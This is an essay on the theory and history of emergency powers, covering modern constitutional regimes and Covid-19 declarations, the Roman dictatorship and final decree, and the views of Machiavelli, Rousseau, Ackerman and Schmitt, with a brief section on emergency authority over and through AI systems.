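# Theories of the State of Exception and Constitutional Dictatorship

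## Emergency powers and the seven questions a model must answer

Emergency powers are powers that a government may use only in a crisis, such as a war, epidemic or flood. They usually let the executive (the president or cabinet, and the officials beneath them) act faster than ordinary law allows, restrict rights it must otherwise respect, and take over work that normally belongs to parliament or regional governments. Around 90 per cent of the world's constitutions have rules on emergency powers, according to Houlihan and Underwood's *Emergency Law Responses and the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021).

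Such rules address a real problem, because laws written for normal times can prevent a government from doing what a crisis requires. A parliament may need weeks to pass a law when a town will flood within hours, and a landowner's property rights may stop engineers from cutting the embankment that would spare the town. If the constitution provides no lawful way to act, the government must either do nothing or break the law. Houlihan and Underwood think either course is more dangerous to democracy than a regulated emergency.

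The opposite danger is that the powers outlast the crisis. In Egypt, emergency rule began as a temporary measure and became the routine way of governing. The German historian Karl Dietrich Bracher warned in *Crisis Government*, an encyclopedia entry from the 1960s, that arrangements meant to protect a constitution can be used to overthrow it under a show of legality. Legal and political thinkers have long disputed whether a constitution can grant extraordinary power and then get it back.

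### The vocabulary

A **state of exception** exists when a government suspends normal legal rules to meet a grave threat. It does not need a declaration. According to Houlihan and Underwood, Rwanda's government used extraordinary powers during the Covid-19 pandemic without basing its orders on any specific legal framework. The German jurist Carl Schmitt and the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben also use the term to make a claim about where law ends.

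A **state of emergency** is a legally defined regime, declared under a constitution or statute, that temporarily gives officials extra powers. Spain declared one in response to Covid-19. National constitutions use different names for these regimes, which can be misleading. Spain's constitution provides for a state of alarm, a state of exception and a state of siege, all of which are states of emergency in the general sense. Morocco's has a single regime, which it calls a "state of exception".

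**Martial law** is rule by the army in place of the civil authorities. During the American Civil War an army commission in Indiana tried a civilian, Lambdin Milligan, and sentenced him to death. The Supreme Court held in 1866 that the army had no power to try him while the civilian courts were open.

A **state of siege** also shifts power towards the army, but under rules that lawmakers set in advance. France put its whole territory under one in August 1914, and Article 36 of its present constitution still provides for it, according to the *Observatory on emergency situations* of the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. The survey *Legal and Extralegal Emergencies* associates martial law with the common-law countries, the state of siege with France and the state of exception with Germany.

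**Derogation** is the temporary suspension of certain rights that a state has agreed by treaty to respect. In March 2020, for example, Latvia notified the Council of Europe that it was derogating from several rights, including freedom of assembly. *Emergency Powers in Response to COVID-19* (Lundgren, Klamberg and colleagues, 2020) lists the conditions set by Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The emergency must threaten "the life of the nation", and the state must proclaim it officially. The measures must go no further than the situation strictly requires, must be consistent with the state's other duties under international law, and must not discriminate solely on grounds such as race or religion. The state must also tell the other parties to the treaty which rights it has suspended and why. Some rights cannot be suspended even in an emergency. *Respect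 for Democracy, Human Rights and the Rule of Law*, by five members of the Venice Commission (Alivizatos, Bílková and colleagues, 2020), identifies the common core of these as the right to life and the bans on torture, slavery and retroactive criminal law.

Many crisis measures need no derogation, because human rights treaties already let states limit some rights for ordinary public reasons. The European Convention on Human Rights, for instance, allows a state to detain people to stop an infectious disease from spreading. This is partly why governments that faced the same virus took different legal paths. Lundgren and colleagues found that 101 of 180 states declared a state of emergency over Covid-19 between January and mid-June 2020. The declarations clustered by region, and almost all came between early March and early April, although the pandemic had by then hit the countries very unequally.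 A declaration is therefore a poor measure of how serious a threat was. The lack of one doesn't prove restraint either. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British public body, rejects the assumption that governments which rely on ordinary powers are unlikely to abuse them.

### Powers from the constitution and powers from statute

Ferejohn and Pasquino (2004), in *The law of the exception*, sorted emergency powers by their legal source. In their constitutional model, the constitution contains a second set of rules for crises, which takes effect only when someone with the authority declares an emergency. In their legislative model, parliament passes an ordinary statute that temporarily gives the executive special powers, and the constitution continues to operate as before.

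Constitutional emergency regimes vary considerably, but Houlihan and Underwood find five common elements: conditions for the declaration, a transfer of power (usually to the executive), limits on its use, limits on its duration, and some form of oversight. Parliaments may pass emergency statutes before or during a crisis. Finland's passed the Emergency Powers Act in 2011, years ahead, and left the executive to trigger it when a crisis came. The French parliament legislated mid-crisis, creating a "state of health emergency" by statute on 23 March 2020, although the constitution already had two crisis provisions, the state of siege and the special presidential powers of Article 16. Norway's parliament also legislated mid-crisis, passing a special law that let the government depart by ordinance from many other laws.

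Like France, a slight majority of the 106 countries in a 2020 survey cited by Houlihan and Underwood relied on ordinary legislation against the pandemic, even though most could have declared a constitutional emergency. Japan's government could not, because earlier abuses had led the drafters of its 1947 constitution to leave out any state of emergency.

Under the statutory route, ordinary government continues. Courts can review the statute and what officials do under it, and parliament can amend it the following week. But legislators drafting in a hurry may forget to include an expiry date, and Alivizatos and colleagues warn that a public health law loose enough to cover every conceivable epidemic may bring about a long-lasting or even permanent emergency. A constitutional declaration is more visible because it has a formal beginning and end, and the rights it cannot touch are written down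 in advance. Arribas (2024), in *Regulating European emergency powers*, prefers this model for the European Union, where the lack of a comprehensive framework has encouraged institutions to improvise. Bracher opposed such provisions when West Germany was debating its own emergency constitution. He thought they encourage their own use and let parties and parliaments escape unpopular decisions.

The word "constitutional" has a wider sense in some of this literature. Alivizatos and colleagues apply it to every emergency power with a written basis, including a statutory one, and contrast these powers with those that an executive claims from unwritten principles. Ferejohn and Pasquino draw their distinction within the written group.

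### Describing emergency power and designing limits for it

Schmitt and Agamben try to describe emergency power rather than recommend how it should work. Schmitt defines the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception, while Agamben argues that the exception has become a normal way of governing. Critics therefore need to show that these claims conflict with historical evidence or rest on confused concepts, not just that their consequences are unwelcome.

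The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter and constitutional lawyer Bruce Ackerman looked for limits on emergency powers that would work in practice. Rossiter asked on what terms a democracy may concentrate power until a crisis is over. Ackerman proposed, among other things, a voting rule that makes each renewal of an emergency harder to obtain than the last. Such limits fail if an ambitious president can get round them or if they leave the government too slow to deal with the crisis.

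Still, a designer of emergency powers has to take a position on the theorists' claims about the exception, because the designs are pointless if law cannot govern an emergency at all. Schmitt argued that nobody can foresee the details of an extreme emergency, so a constitution can only indicate who may act. The usual reply is that lawmakers can settle a procedure without foreseeing the danger, by deciding who declares an emergency, who votes on it and when the powers lapse. Many dangers are foreseeable anyway, including floods in river valleys and the influenza outbreaks that health ministries plan for.

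Alivizatos and colleagues call these positions the sovereignty approach and the rule-of-law approach, and report that international law and virtually all national legal systems follow the second. That is strong evidence about what states have written down, but a follower of Schmitt would answer that it doesn't show whether the rules hold when a government believes the state's survival is at stake.

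The designer of an emergency-powers model can accept that law may not cover everything. The legal scholar Oren Gross, for example, would let officials in a grave crisis break the law openly, provided they then submit to public judgment.

### The seven questions

These theories differ so much that they are easier to compare when applied to the same emergency. Bracher proposed five questions for any system of crisis government: who proclaims the emergency, when a crisis exists, what crisis government means in practice, which controls remain, and how it ends. A fuller list has seven: who declares the emergency, who receives the powers, what those powers suspend, for how long, who can stop the emergency, who carries out the orders, and what follows.

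Suppose that a deadly new virus appears in a port city.

Someone must first decide that the outbreak is an emergency. Alivizatos and colleagues would give that decision to parliament, or to the executive with parliament's approval, and would let a declaration take effect before the vote only when the matter is particularly urgent. Houlihan and Underwood find that about 60 per cent of constitutions with emergency provisions require the legislature to take part, rising to 73 per cent among those in democracies. In Fiji, approval must come within 24 hours. The declaration also needs a ground, and an epidemic may not clearly provide one, because only a handful of constitutions expressly mention health emergencies. Liberia's constitution refers to war and civil unrest, but the country has applied those provisions to disease.

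Emergency powers might go to the health minister, the president, an army commander, or the national cabinet at the expense of the regions. In India, the central government can take over any or all of a state government's functions. Bracher wanted one body to declare an emergency and another to gain power from it, as in the Roman Republic, where a consul named the dictator who would deal with the crisis.

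In the port city, the government would first suspend freedom of movement and public assembly, and perhaps the limits on hospital working hours. Changes to how the government itself works are more serious. India's rules allow elections to be delayed by up to a year, whereas in Spain and Portugal parliament and the courts keep their normal functions. South Africa's constitution has a table of rights that no emergency law may suspend. Suspension also happens in stages, and Alivizatos and colleagues distinguish between activating a power and applying it. Parliament might activate a power to seal off districts, and health officials might then apply it to three streets near the docks. Each step needs its own justification, because a power that the city as a whole needs may be unnecessary in those three streets.

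The duration of emergency powers is easier to settle for a flood, which visibly ends when the water falls. An epidemic comes back in waves, and people can disagree about whether it is over, so a fixed end date matters more. Most constitutions with emergency provisions set a limit of two to six months, after which the powers lapse unless renewed. In South Africa, an absolute majority of the legislature can approve the first declaration, but renewals need three-fifths. Ackerman's "supermajoritarian escalator" extends this idea by raising the required majority over successive renewals.

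Before the date arrives, a parliament may be able to vote the emergency down, or a court may strike out a measure. During the pandemic, Kosovo's Constitutional Court struck out a restriction on movement because it rested on a decree rather than an act of the legislature. Courts can also require stronger measures, as when judges in Brazil ordered lockdowns that the president opposed. *The Bound Executive* (2021) used the events of 2020 to examine the common belief that checks on the executive effectively vanish in a crisis. Houlihan and Underwood found that formal oversight by courts and legislatures generally worked in democracies but was often weak or absent in authoritarian and backsliding states. They also caution that legislative inquiries often began only after the emergency measures had ended.

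Emergency measures need people to carry them out, such as police officers to staff barriers, nurses to take samples and clerks to issue permits. Bracher's list has no separate question about these people, perhaps because he could assume that they would do the work. But it matters who they are. Houlihan and Underwood describe a growing use of the military in emergency responses, with a long-term risk that soldiers become a normal presence in civilian life. A state can also conscript help, since the European Convention exempts service exacted in an emergency from its ban on forced labour. However, both officials and conscripts can work slowly, ask for written orders or refuse.

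When the virus finally recedes, the special rules ideally lapse, parliament holds an inquiry, and people whom officials confined unlawfully can sue. Lawmakers may instead shield officials who exceeded their authority for the public good. Alivizatos and colleagues contemplate such a change to civil law, and they also insist that emergency decrees should not permanently change legislation, which is a real temptation for a ministry that finds its new powers convenient. Bracher considered ending the emergency the "acid test" of any emergency system, and he would not leave that decision to the executive that enjoys the powers.

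### Power over AI systems and power through them

The same questions apply to emergency authority over artificial intelligence, which takes two forms. One is orders *against* AI systems. A government might order a company to shut down a highly capable AI system, meaning one that can carry out long and complex tasks with little human direction, or might cut the electricity to the data centre on which it runs. The AI system is then the source of the danger, like the virus in an epidemic or the river in a flood. The rights suspended are mostly those of the system's owner and users, and engineers and police officers can carry out the order.

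In the other form, AI systems carry out the orders. In the port city, an AI system could check travel permits, select households for quarantine and send out fines. The danger is still the virus and the restrictions still fall on the residents, but the answer to the sixth question has changed because software has replaced the officers and clerks. Both forms can occur in one crisis, for example when a ministry uses one AI system to find and disable copies of another.

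## The Roman dictatorship

The Roman Republic had an emergency office that later writers have treated as the original constitutional dictatorship. Between 501 and 202 BC the Romans appointed a dictator about 85 times, each time to complete a particular task and then resign. The modern sense of "dictator" as a ruler without limits owes much to Sulla and Caesar, generals who revived the title in the first century BC.

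Rome normally had no single head of government. Each year voters elected magistrates, or public officials, who ran their own areas of business largely independently. The most senior were the two consuls, who had equal authority and commanded the armies. The historian Devereaux (2022), in *Collections*, compares this to a United States in which voters elected every cabinet member and none reported to another. The arrangement guarded against kingship but made it hard for anyone to take charge. Since the Romans had no written constitution, historians infer the rules of the dictatorship mostly from what dictators did.

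### How a dictator took office

The Senate, a council of former magistrates that could advise but not legislate, usually began the process by recommending that the consuls appoint a dictator. One of the consuls then named him at night. If both consuls were in the city and disagreed about the choice, they drew lots. The consul could name anyone except himself, and usually picked a former consul with experience of command. An assembly of citizens may then have confirmed the dictator's *imperium*, the power to lead armies and hold courts, although historians know of no case in which it refused.

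Each dictator received a stated task. The most common was "for the business to be done", which in practice meant a war. Others were to put down sedition, to hold elections while both consuls were away, or to hammer a ritual nail into the wall of Jupiter's temple. In 216 BC the Romans appointed a dictator to refill the Senate after so many senators had died in the defeat at Cannae. Many dictators were therefore not dealing with emergencies in the modern sense.

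The dictator chose a deputy, the master of the horse, whom he could not dismiss and whose post ended with his own. The people interfered with this arrangement once, in 217 BC, during the war against Hannibal, when they forced Marcus Minucius on the dictator Fabius Maximus as his deputy and later gave Minucius equal powers. Fabius soon had to rescue Minucius from a battle he was losing.

Within his assigned task, a dictator outranked all other magistrates, who stayed in office and were supposed to follow his lead. He could raise troops, command them and sentence people to death. But he depended on the Senate for money, and he could not make laws on his own authority, only propose them to an assembly. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) adds that he could not start an offensive war or judge civil cases.

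It is less clear whether a citizen could appeal against a dictator. In the older view, which Ellopos reproduces, citizens could appeal only if the dictator allowed it. Devereaux says the dictator had no power over the tribunes, the officials whom the common people elected to protect them. Ancient writers support both views, but they also describe tribunes threatening to veto dictators' elections and citizens appealing against dictators, which favours Devereaux.

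A dictator was expected to resign once he had finished his task. Manius Valerius, appointed in 494 BC to fight a war, won it and then urged the Senate to compromise with the discontented poor at home. When the senators refused, he told them that he could not settle the quarrel with powers given him for a war, and he resigned to popular acclaim. Devereaux thinks an ambitious dictator often had good reason to resign early. He had only a few months to gain anything by staying, whereas a reputation for public spirit would help him for the rest of his career.

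### The consul's incentive

Ackerman admires the rule that a consul could not name himself dictator. A consul who agreed to a dictatorship put another man above him until the crisis ended, so he had good reason to refuse unless the danger was real. A president who both declares an emergency and receives the emergency powers has an incentive to declare one even when the danger is not real.

The incentive seems to have been weaker in practice than Ackerman suggests. Devereaux finds only one occasion, in 431 BC, on which the consuls defied the Senate's advice to appoint a dictator, and the tribunes made them give way. The Romans also appointed dictators fairly often, including fourteen during the 23 years of the Second Samnite War in the late fourth century. This is partly because the request came from the Senate, whose members gave up no office by making it. A consul who was away fighting also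 lost little when a dictator held an election for him.

The rule prevented a consul from using his own authority to make himself dictator, but he could still ask his colleague to name him. The rule also did not ensure a good choice. In 249 BC the Senate told Publius Claudius Pulcher, who had just bungled a military command, to appoint a dictator. He was so angry that he named his own freedman, a former slave who could not have stood for any regular magistracy. The appointment was valid, but public outcry forced the man to step down.

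### Cincinnatus and the seven questions

The most famous dictator is Lucius Quinctius Cincinnatus, whose story Livy told more than four centuries after its supposed date of 458 BC. The Aequi, a neighbouring people, had trapped the consul Minucius and his army in their camp. The Senate recalled the other consul, Nautius, decided he could not handle the danger, and called for a dictator. The formal declaration would have fallen to Nautius, the only consul free to act.

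The powers went to Cincinnatus, a former consul whom the Senate's messengers found working on his small farm. He closed the shops, banned private business and halted the courts. (The Romans called such a halt a *iustitium*, which later became important to Agamben.) Then he ordered every man of military age to report before sunset with five days' food and twelve wooden stakes. These citizens marched through the night and used the stakes to fence in the Aequi, who surrendered.

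Cincinnatus had received the office for six months and resigned on the sixteenth day. Nobody could easily have stopped him sooner. The tribunes had the standing to obstruct him, but Livy writes that they were too afraid. This mattered because Cincinnatus stayed on after his victory for the trial of Marcus Volscius, whose testimony had driven Cincinnatus's son into exile. Volscius was convicted while the tribunes kept quiet. Ordinary government then resumed, except that Minucius had to give up his consulship for having let the enemy trap him.

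Even the story Romans told to illustrate selfless service has a dictator staying on for a family matter. The story may not be good evidence of what happened in 458 BC. Key to Umbria's *Roman Republic* notes that the surviving sources record only about twenty dictatorships before 367 BC, many of very doubtful authenticity. After that date, the evidence becomes more reliable and dictators become much more regular.

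### Did any dictator overstay?

Ackerman, relying on Rossiter's *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), writes that about ninety dictators served over three hundred years and that none broke the six-month limit. If true, this would suggest that a fixed, non-renewable term made the office safe.

The fullest recent study, the historian Mark Wilson's *Dictator: The Evolution of the Roman Dictatorship* (2021), found 85 dictatorships, held by 67 men, before the end of the war with Hannibal. Ninety is therefore a little high for the number of appointments and much too high for the number of people. More importantly, according to *Dictator* (2022), a review of the book in the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review*, Wilson found that some dictators stayed in office for more than six months. He doubts that a general limit existed at all. Livy and another ancient historian, Dionysius, mention six months for the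 first dictators, but Wilson thinks that dictators were soon expected instead to resign when they had completed their task.

By that standard, the dictators' record is almost as good as Rossiter and Ackerman claimed. Wilson found that only one of 66 dictators tried to stay in office beyond his mandate. Others took on extra work, such as a second military task or an election, but at someone else's request.

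One of Wilson's arguments against the six-month rule is weak. He reasons that if the limit had been real, Sulla, who served for much longer, would not have broken it and risked invalidating his acts as dictator. But Sulla had an army in Rome and took office by a procedure that broke several other customs, so his conduct is poor evidence of which customs existed. The long terms of earlier dictators are better evidence against the rule.

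According to Díaz Fernández (2023), in *Mark B. Wilson, Dictator. The Evolution of the Roman Dictatorship*, Wilson attributes the willing departure of so many dictators to need and trust. The Romans trusted the consul to choose the right man and the dictator to leave when the need had passed, and they relied on custom rather than statute. Devereaux puts more weight on the dictator's lack of means to stay in power. His soldiers were citizens who would have had to help abolish their own voting assemblies, and they had not served under him long enough to become personally loyal. The rest of the government also remained in place and could refuse to cooperate.

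The case of Lucius Manlius shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. In 363 BC the Romans made him dictator to hammer in the ritual nail, but he began raising troops for a war. He resigned after all the tribunes opposed him, though Livy could not tell whether force or shame had moved him. A prosecutor charged him the following year.

A modern state could easily copy the Roman dictatorship's six-month limit. But if Wilson is right, custom restrained dictators rather than the limit, and a state cannot copy a custom by writing it into a constitution. Big Think also finds the limit an unconvincing explanation, because dictators could change the constitution and often did. However, they needed an assembly to vote for the changes.

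### From the dictator to the final decree

After 202 BC the Romans stopped appointing dictators for almost 120 years because they had found other ways to deal with crises. Rome's wars were now far from Italy and often lasted several years, so the Senate extended the commands of former consuls and praetors (the rank below consul) to fight them. A former consul assigned to a single war was much like a dictator, except that Rome could have several at once. This also left at least one consul free to stay in the city and hold elections.

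The Senate's own ambitions also contributed to the dictatorship's disuse. In 186 BC it managed the suppression of the Bacchic cults itself, where an earlier generation might have called for a dictator. Wilson argues that the nobles preferred to act together and had become reluctant to trust one man. Díaz Fernández points out that nobody seems to have asked for a dictator even when the rebel slave army of Spartacus threatened Rome in the 70s BC.

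The Senate developed what historians call the final decree, or *senatus consultum ultimum*, to deal with violence inside the city. It advised the consuls to see that the republic came to no harm. The Senate first used it in 121 BC against the reformer Gaius Gracchus, whose supporters had occupied one of Rome's hills. The consul Lucius Opimius attacked them, and Gracchus and many of his followers died.

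The decree was quicker to use than the dictatorship because it required no new official, but it lacked most of that office's safeguards. The consuls kept their power and gained freedom of action, with only a vague task and no stated end. Above all, it was unclear what the decree made legal. The Senate couldn't change the law, and a law that Gracchus himself had carried barred magistrates from putting citizens to death without a trial authorised by the people. The consuls' defenders replied that men who took up arms against the state had lost this protection. A tribune prosecuted Opimius before the popular assembly in 120 BC and the people acquitted him, but the acquittal didn't settle the question for later cases.

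The question returned in 63 BC, when the consul Cicero uncovered a plot by the senator Catiline to seize power. The Senate had passed the final decree in October. In December Cicero arrested five of Catiline's allies in Rome and asked the Senate what to do with them. Julius Caesar proposed imprisonment, Cato the Younger argued for death, and the Senate sided with Cato. Cicero had the five men strangled that evening without a trial. Many Romans hailed him as the saviour of the state. In 58 BC, however, his enemy Clodius, then a tribune, passed a law exiling anyone who had executed a citizen without trial. Cicero left Rome, and a mob destroyed his house. The people voted to recall him the following year.

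A consul acting under the Senate's final decree could not know whether he was using a lawful power or committing a crime that the public might later forgive. This uncertainty may have made some consuls more careful, but it did not save the men Cicero executed. It also meant that Cicero's punishment depended on which faction was in control five years later. Under the older dictatorship, a consul who wanted someone to have greater powers at least had to grant them explicitly, by naming him dictator.

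### Sulla and Caesar

Sulla revived the dictatorship in 82 BC, after winning a civil war. One consul was dead and the other had fled. Customarily, the Senate would then choose an *interrex*, a caretaker who held office for five days, to run an election for new consuls. The senators chose one, but Sulla had him propose a law making Sulla dictator instead. The senators had good reason to comply, since Sulla had held a meeting of the Senate while his soldiers massacred six thousand prisoners within earshot.

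Sulla was appointed dictator to reform the constitution of the Republic, a task no earlier dictator had been given. He could make laws without an assembly, add and remove senators and ignore the tribunes, and his powers had no time limit. Devereaux concludes that this was a new office that kept the old name. Schmitt drew a similar contrast between commissarial and sovereign dictatorship.

Wilson judges Sulla less harshly. He thinks Sulla was trying to follow the early dictators when he worked to restore what he took to be the old Republic and resigned once he thought he had done so. Wilson also notes that Sulla ordered his purges as a general, before he became dictator. The two historians are partly describing different things. Sulla's route to office and his powers had little in common with those of the earlier dictators, but his resignation did resemble theirs. He resigned entirely by choice,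 since nobody could force him out.

The Senate's final decree helped make Julius Caesar the next dictator. The Senate passed it against him in January 49 BC, when he was refusing to give up his command in Gaul, and he responded by invading Italy. Later that year a praetor proposed a law that made Caesar dictator. He held the office for eleven days, long enough to run the elections in which he became consul. He became dictator again in 48 BC, and in 46 BC he took the office for ten years. Early in 44 BC he became *dictator perpetuo*, usually translated as dictator for life.

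The Bryn Mawr review of *Dictator* reports Wilson's view that *perpetuo* meant "without interruption", so Caesar might have intended to resign eventually. This would have made little difference to other Romans, who had no means of making him resign. A group of senators killed him within two months. Mark Antony, his former master of the horse, then had the popular assembly pass a law that abolished the dictatorship and made it a capital crime to propose or accept one.

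### Machiavelli and Rousseau defend the office

*Dictatorship*, an encyclopedia article, credits the Florentine writer Niccolò Machiavelli with first distinguishing dictatorship as a republican institution from dictatorship as despotism. In book I, chapter 34 of his *Discourses on Livy*, written around 1517, he answers the charge that the office had led Rome into tyranny by arguing that Caesar already had power and would have found another title if this one had not existed. He blames the long military commands that let generals win their armies' personal loyalty. Modern historians largely agree. Devereaux points out that Sulla was a consul and Caesar a proconsul when they marched on Rome, and that years of continuous command had made their soldiers loyal to them.

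Machiavelli also argues that a republic should have a lawful procedure for emergencies ready in advance. Republics are slow because their officials must consult one another, so one without such a procedure must either keep its laws and perish or break them. Breaking them is dangerous even when it works, because people get used to it, and someone with worse motives can later use the same excuse.

Machiavelli's defence of the dictatorship depends on several conditions. The dictator must serve for a short time and deal only with the danger for which he was appointed. He may decide alone on remedies and punish without appeal, but he may not reduce the powers of the Senate or the people, or replace the city's institutions. The people must also not be corrupt, which is the hardest condition to put into law. Machiavelli thought the consuls named the dictator because submitting to one was humiliating,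 and people mind a wound less when they inflict it on themselves. He expected the choice to help a consul accept his loss of power, which Ackerman treats as a reason for the consul to resist.

Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued in book IV, chapter 6 of *The Social Contract* (1762) that a state may perish if it can never suspend its laws, because lawmakers cannot foresee everything. He reserved emergency measures for the greatest dangers and distinguished two cases. If the government only needs to act faster, the state can concentrate power in one or two of the government's existing members, as Rome did with the final decree. If the laws themselves prevent the state from saving itself, it can name a supreme chief who temporarily suspends them. This chief can do anything except make laws. His term must be very short and nobody may extend it, because a dictatorship that continues after the crisis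 is either tyrannical or useless.

Rousseau thought that the Romans of Cicero's day had become too afraid of the dictatorship. He argued that a dictator could have dealt with Catiline lawfully, whereas Cicero had to exceed his powers, and deserved both the honour he received and his exile. This is a fair criticism of the final decree, but Rousseau is too confident about the alternative. By 63 BC Romans remembered the dictatorship mainly for Sulla, and the trust on which the early office depended had largely gone. Rousseau also assumed that Roman dictators could serve for only six months. If Wilson is right, Rousseau's ban on extensions has less support in Roman history than he believed, although his reason for it doesn't depend on Rome.

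### Ackerman's objection

Ackerman calls the Roman model clever but neither desirable nor practical today. Roman aristocrats took turns in office, and the consuls changed every year. Modern democracies have professional politicians who spend their lives trying to reach the top, and voters choose the most experienced of them to govern. He argues that it would be odd to replace an experienced leader such as Winston Churchill with a temporary dictator just when things became most difficult.

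The example is not ideal for Ackerman's purpose, because Churchill himself replaced Neville Chamberlain in May 1940, eight months into the war. But Ackerman's main point still holds, because Chamberlain fell because he had lost the confidence of too many members of parliament, not because the emergency required a new office-holder.

The Roman incentive also depended on the consul giving up little. He lost first place for a few months of a one-year term and could expect other commands later. A prime minister who had to step aside to declare an emergency might be ending her career, so she might delay until it was too late. Modern governments also have less need of the office. A Roman dictator gave a divided executive a single head, and most states now have one permanently. Devereaux judges that the dictator was, if anything, weaker than most modern prime ministers.

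However, the Roman system combined two rules. It gave emergency powers to a new person, and it barred whoever conferred those powers from receiving them. Ackerman's objection applies only to the first rule, which a modern state probably should not adopt. A modern state can keep the second by leaving the president or prime minister in office and giving someone else the power to declare an emergency.

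Parliament is the obvious equivalent of the consul, but not a very close one. In many countries the prime minister's party holds the majority in parliament, so those who vote for an emergency expect their own party to gain power, whereas a consul who named a dictator acquired a superior. The separation between those who declare an emergency and those who gain power from it is more genuine when a declaration or renewal also needs votes from the opposition, whose members are giving extra powers to a rival. Ackerman draws a related lesson from Rome. He gives up the idea of replacing the executive and looks for other political checks, in which minority parties have a large role.

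## Schmitt on dictatorship and the sovereign decision

Carl Schmitt (1888–1985) also started from the Roman dictator, but he was less interested in how to restrain the office than in what kind of power its holder had. In *Dictatorship* (1921), he described an official who temporarily sets the law aside to save it. In *Political Theology* (1922), he argued that every legal order depends on someone who can suspend it.

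Schmitt had firsthand experience of emergency rule. According to Michael Hoelzl and Graham Ward, who translated Schmitt's *Dictatorship*, in 1915 he joined an army staff in Munich that administered martial law in Bavaria. He was still working there in April 1919, when radical socialists proclaimed a soviet republic in the city and government forces crushed it within weeks. While he was writing the book, Germany's first president, Friedrich Ebert, was using emergency powers against revolts from the left and right.

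### The commissioned official

In a 1926 article, which the journal Endnotes has published in English, Schmitt defined dictatorship as the use of state power without legal constraints to overcome an abnormal situation such as war or civil unrest. The dictator therefore needs some idea of the normal situation he is trying to reach, and there must be legal barriers that he sets aside to reach it.

A dictator also needs a commission, a task given to him by someone else. Schmitt distinguished between laws and measures. A law is a general rule, and one can ask whether an official has complied with it. A measure is a step suited to one situation, such as blowing up a bridge before the enemy arrives, and the only question is whether it works. Because a dictator acts through measures, he has great freedom in how he carries out his task, but he cannot choose a different one. John McCormick's *The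 Dilemmas of Dictatorship* quotes Schmitt's warning that a dictatorship is mere despotism unless it has the purpose of "making itself superfluous".

In a commissarial dictatorship, someone receives a commission to protect an existing constitution, suspends part of it and then restores it. Schmitt's model was the Roman dictator, but he also wrote a long digression on Albrecht von Wallenstein, a general in the Thirty Years War. The Holy Roman Emperor, Ferdinand II, recalled Wallenstein to raise an army against the Swedes and gave him wide powers over it. Those powers still belonged to the emperor, and Ferdinand revoked them in January 1634 because he suspected Wallenstein of treason. Officers loyal to the emperor killed Wallenstein a month later. Ferdinand could end the commission only because most of the army obeyed him rather than its general.

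### Constituent power and sovereign dictatorship

Constituent power is the power to make a constitution. It cannot come from the constitution itself, which does not yet exist when the power is used. A parliament that passes a tax law, by contrast, uses a power that the constitution has given it. The French revolutionary writer Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès attributed constituent power to the nation, and Schmitt took the idea from him.

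A sovereign dictatorship relies on constituent power and claims a commission from the people. It sets the existing constitution aside to create a new one. Schmitt thought this form first appeared in the French Revolution, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt*. Earlier, an absolute king could suspend the law on his own authority, so he was not a dictator, and the commissioners he sent out to act in his name were not sovereign. The revolutionary governments claimed the same power to suspend the law, but as agents of the French people.

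Schmitt's German example was the National Assembly of 1919. After the Kaiser fell in November 1918, a provisional government took over, and the workers' and soldiers' councils agreed to the election of an assembly to write a constitution. It first met in Weimar on 6 February 1919. The constitution of 1871 was no longer in force and had not yet been replaced, so no law limited what the Assembly could do. Renato Cristi explains in *Schmitt on Sovereignty and Constituent Power* that Schmitt nevertheless considered the Assembly an agent of the German people, who were sovereign and could, in principle, withdraw its authority at any moment. The dictatorship ended that August, when the Weimar Constitution took effect.

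The Assembly was elected, and it finished its work within a few months. But the 1926 article also counts as a sovereign dictatorship a revolutionary party that seizes power in the name of the people's true will and decides for itself when the people are ready to express that will freely. Schmitt had the Russian Bolsheviks in mind. In 1921 he complained that communists claimed the right to overthrow the liberal state because the time was ripe, and then kept their own dictatorship because the time was not yet ripe. Citizens cannot judge a sovereign dictator by whether he restores a constitution they already know, as they can a commissarial dictator, because the constitution he is working towards does not yet exist.

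The people's right to cancel the commission is also hard to use. Cristi notes that Schmitt, in his *Constitutional Theory* (1928), described the people as an unorganised body whose real will others may falsify. Somebody must speak for the people, and that person effectively controls the commission. Schmitt also thought that constituent power remains "outside and above" a constitution after its adoption, so a politician who claims to speak for the people always has a reason to override it. *Carl Schmitt and the Problem of Constitutional Guardianship* makes the related criticism that Schmitt, who wanted to restrain parliamentary majorities, only replaced their potential tyranny with that of a popular sovereign.

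### The argument of *Political Theology*

The book, which George Schwab translated into English, begins: "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." Its title comes from Schmitt's claim that the main concepts of modern state theory are theological concepts in secular form. He compares the exception in law to the miracle in theology. The argument itself does not need the comparison, and it has four steps:

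1. Legal rules presuppose a normal situation.
2. No rule can list in advance every threat to the state or every remedy it may need.
3. Someone must therefore decide that the normal situation has failed, and what to do about it.
4. Whoever makes that decision is the sovereign.

Schmitt reserves the word "exception" for the suspension of the entire legal order, so many emergency decrees and police measures do not qualify. The constitution need not name the sovereign. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, it is enough that some person or institution can in fact suspend the law.

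Schmitt is right that rules depend on normal conditions. If a law requires that every prisoner see a judge within a day, officials can follow it only when there is a judge, a courtroom and a safe way to get there. In a city under bombardment, officials who insist on following this law may delay an evacuation without helping any prisoner.

However, these conditions rarely fail all at once. When a flood closes the courts in one valley, contracts and marriages there remain valid, and theft is still a crime. States also write rules specifically for abnormal conditions, such as the laws of war, which protect prisoners even during a battle. If a rule's conditions have failed, that is a reason to suspend that rule. There is reason to suspend the whole legal order only if the conditions for every rule have failed, in which case suspending it would change little.

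Schmitt is also right that lawmakers cannot list every threat and remedy, but lawyers routinely handle the unforeseen with open standards. Drivers must take reasonable care, for example, and judges apply this standard to accidents that no legislator imagined. An emergency statute can similarly authorise whatever measures are "necessary".

Schmitt argues that someone must decide what is necessary, because the wording of a legal standard never completely settles it. He thought this was true of all law. In his view, every judgment contains something that a judge cannot deduce from the rule, and even a mistaken judgment can be legally valid. This is a good point, but it applies to routine matters such as parking fines as much as to civil wars. If filling the gap between a rule and a case made someone sovereign, every magistrate would be sovereign. Something else must therefore distinguish Schmitt's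 sovereign from a magistrate. The main difference is that nobody controls the sovereign.

Schmitt holds that someone must decide that normality has failed. His best reason is that in a serious conflict every party claims to act for the public good. An army command, a council of merchants and a revolutionary party will have very different ideas of public order, and their dispute may continue until someone can settle it. But an assembly could settle it, or several bodies acting one after another.

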